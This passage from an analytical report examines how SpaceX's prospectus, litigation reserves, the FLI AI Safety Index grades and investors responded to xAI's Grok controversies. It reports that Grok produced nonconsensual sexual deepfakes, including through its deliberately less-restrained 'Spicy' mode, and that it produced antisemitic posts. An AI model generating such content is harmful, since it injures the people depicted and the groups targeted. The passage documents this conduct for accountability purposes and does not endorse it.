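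The departures of xAI's last co-founders other than Musk overlapped with the sale to SpaceX and a $20 billion bridge loan, but both deals went ahead. Losing every co-founder but one would alarm investors in an ordinary start-up, and some contracts let a fund stop investing if named people leave. At xAI, Musk was probably the only founder whose departure would have mattered to SpaceX or the banks. The only known objection from an investor group came after the listing, when SOC complained to the SEC that SpaceX had not told buyers about the departures.

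### What SpaceX tells its shareholders about Grok

In April 2026, before SpaceX's listing documents were public, The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported that they warned investors the company could lose access to some markets because of the deepfake inquiries.

The June version of the prospectus goes further. It describes Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode as features that SpaceX designed to be less restrained, and concedes that they carry "heightened risks", including sexual images that people did not consent to. A shareholder can therefore see that the company knew of the danger and chose to keep selling the modes. The warnings cover several ways in which this could cost SpaceX money:

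- Regulators could fine it or shut Grok out of a country, which had already happened.
- Apple or Google could remove its apps for breaking their rules on content.
- Users and advertisers could leave.
- New laws, such as those in the EU, California and New York, could force it to change or withdraw the less restrained modes.

Two of the inquiries it names concern children. In February 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises xAI's handling of personal data in Europe, opened a large investigation into how Grok uses people's data on X, including children's. The US Federal Trade Commission has asked xAI and other companies how they checked that their chatbots were safe as companions for children and teenagers.

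These passages would help a shareholder write a letter to the board, but they give no figures for how much the modes earn, how many images Grok refuses to make, or how much it would cost to withdraw the modes. Without these figures, an investor can't work out whether "Spicy" mode is worth its legal risk, even on purely financial grounds.

SpaceX reported for the second quarter that it had set aside $354 million for lawsuit losses that were "probable and reasonably estimable" (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). The disputes include cases over Grok's deepfakes, privacy and patents (Swift, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, 2026). SpaceX said it would defend itself vigorously in the cases over X and Grok (Economía Digital, *Musk provisiona 354 millones en SpaceX por litigios con X y Grok*,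 2026).

The $354 million SpaceX had set aside was a third less than at the end of 2025, although people kept filing suits over the images. SpaceX may have paid or settled some older claims. New cases also tend to be missing from such totals, because a company sets money aside only once it can estimate a likely loss. Even if all the money were for Grok, it would be less than two days of SpaceX's third-quarter capital spending.

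In October SpaceX told investors that Virginia was considering legal action, according to Stanciuc, so shareholders had about a month's notice of that suit. Otherwise the third-quarter report contains little new information about risk. SpaceX refers readers to the previous quarter's report and the final prospectus for its main list of risks, and the sections on legal proceedings and risk factors share one page with four others.

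### Independent ratings

The most regular outside assessment of xAI is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes it about twice a year. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, so it has no obvious reason to mark his company down. Seven AI researchers and governance experts read the evidence on each company and grade it from A to F in six areas. The index averages their grades, counting a C as 2 and a D as 1.

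xAI's grades fell in every area where they could still fall between Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July:

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D- |
| Current harms | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
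| Information sharing | C | D |
| **Overall** | **D (1.17)** | **F (0.65)** |

xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh, which sounds worse than it is. In December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth, so a small change could move a company several places. The fall of 0.52 points is more informative. Anthropic's score barely moved over the same period, and only the Chinese company DeepSeek lost more than xAI. The July index also added two new measures, but both were in current harms, where xAI already had an F.

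The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fits the report of "two or three" safety staff in January. It also found that xAI did not test whether a model could carry out AI research itself, an ability that could speed up the development of more dangerous systems. The panel found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's limits to a decision about release, so xAI could still release a model that exceeded them.

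xAI did better on paperwork than on conduct. Its grade for safety frameworks was above those of four of the other companies, some of which had published no framework at all. The leading companies were slipping too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with only a C+, and the index criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause dangerous work. An investor who wanted a strong safety record would have had trouble finding one anywhere, though xAI's was well below the best.

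The grades are expert opinions rather than measurements. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai returned the index's survey, but xAI didn't, so any good practice xAI hadn't made public wouldn't have counted toward its grades.

The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it doesn't cover xAI's 30 June framework or Grok 4.7, the current version, released on 21 September. It is unclear how much xAI has published about its safety tests of Grok 4.7.

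### What investors are known to have said

In January 2026 The Atlantic asked several of xAI's largest investors about the deepfakes. None of them commented, according to *All's quiet on the xAI investor front* (2026). Nvidia and AMD, which had invested in xAI and supplied chips, also stayed silent, as did Google and Apple, whose app stores distribute Grok.

There may be innocent reasons for their silence. Fund managers rarely discuss a private company with reporters, and an investor pressing Musk in private would have had good reason not to embarrass him. But the funds could have said in one sentence that they expected xAI to stop the images, with little legal or financial risk. Fidelity and BlackRock manage money for millions of people, some of whom would have wanted such a statement.

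No xAI investor is known to have made a public statement, written a letter, sold shares or refused to invest over Grok's deepfakes or antisemitic posts. The lack of known sales means little, because selling was difficult before the listing and lock-ups then prevented it until August. Since then, a fund could have sold over Grok without saying why.

Refusals by funds that had never backed xAI are better documented. Before the listing, AkademikerPension, a Danish fund with about $25 billion, said it would not buy SpaceX shares. The Next Web's *A Danish pension fund has blacklisted SpaceX, calling it grossly overvalued* reports that its investment chief, Anders Schelde, thought the company could not reasonably be worth more than $1 trillion and that Musk's voting control made it practically uninvestable. Chief Investment Officer's *Danish Pension Fund Blacklists SpaceX* quotes a statement in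 which Schelde said Musk's stories seemed to influence the price more than economic reality did.

Velliv, another Danish pension provider, excluded SpaceX after the listing, European Pensions reported in *Denmark's Velliv bars SpaceX from investment portfolio* (2026). Velliv worried that automatic buying by index funds would temporarily prop up the price. Some of its own money was in such funds, so it had to decide to keep SpaceX out.

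Both funds gave price and governance as their reasons. Levine and the other American pension officials who wrote to SpaceX in May also concentrated on votes and access to the courts. Institutional investors have experts and standard policies on these subjects, and a legal duty to act on them. Few employ anyone who can judge the quality of a model card. A fund can also defend a complaint about voting rights as protecting its clients' money, whereas a complaint about deepfakes might sound political.

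The Danish refusals cost SpaceX almost nothing. If AkademikerPension had invested 1 percent of its money in the listing, it would have supplied $250 million, or 0.3 percent of the $86 billion SpaceX raised.

### What the share price can show

If investors had seen Grok's failures as a serious threat to xAI, one would expect the next buyers to pay less. They never did.

| Event | Price per xAI share before | Next price | Who paid or set the next price |
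|---|---|---|---|
| Missed policy deadline, May 2025 | $21.65 | $36.56 | Series D buyers, including SpaceX |
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | $36.56 | $75.46 | Series E buyers |
| Deepfakes, from December 2025 | $75.46 | $75.46 | Tesla, Humain and SpaceX |

These prices are a poor test of what investors thought about safety. Investors were paying more for AI companies in general, so xAI's price could double even if safety problems had held it down. If the antisemitic posts had lowered xAI's value by 5 percent, for example, Series E would have sold for about $79 without them instead of $75.46, and nobody could have seen the difference. The deepfakes are a better test because the price was the same before and after them. But xAI had fixed that price in the autumn, and Musk ran two of the three companies that accepted it in January and February.

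SpaceX's listing was the first time after the deepfakes that a large group of independent buyers set a price. They could read SpaceX's warnings about Grok before buying, and they paid the equivalent of $96.73 for each old xAI share, 28 percent more than Series E buyers had paid. But they were also buying into a rocket business, Starlink and a contract to rent computers to Anthropic, so even this price doesn't show what they thought of Grok.

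Buyers may also have judged, correctly, that the failures would cost xAI little. The three countries that blocked Grok restored access within about three weeks, and the money set aside for lawsuits is small for a company of SpaceX's size. An investor can be appalled by the deepfakes and still conclude that they hardly affect the share's value. Large fines or a lasting ban from a big market would change that conclusion. The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon are an early test of whether US states can make such failures expensive.
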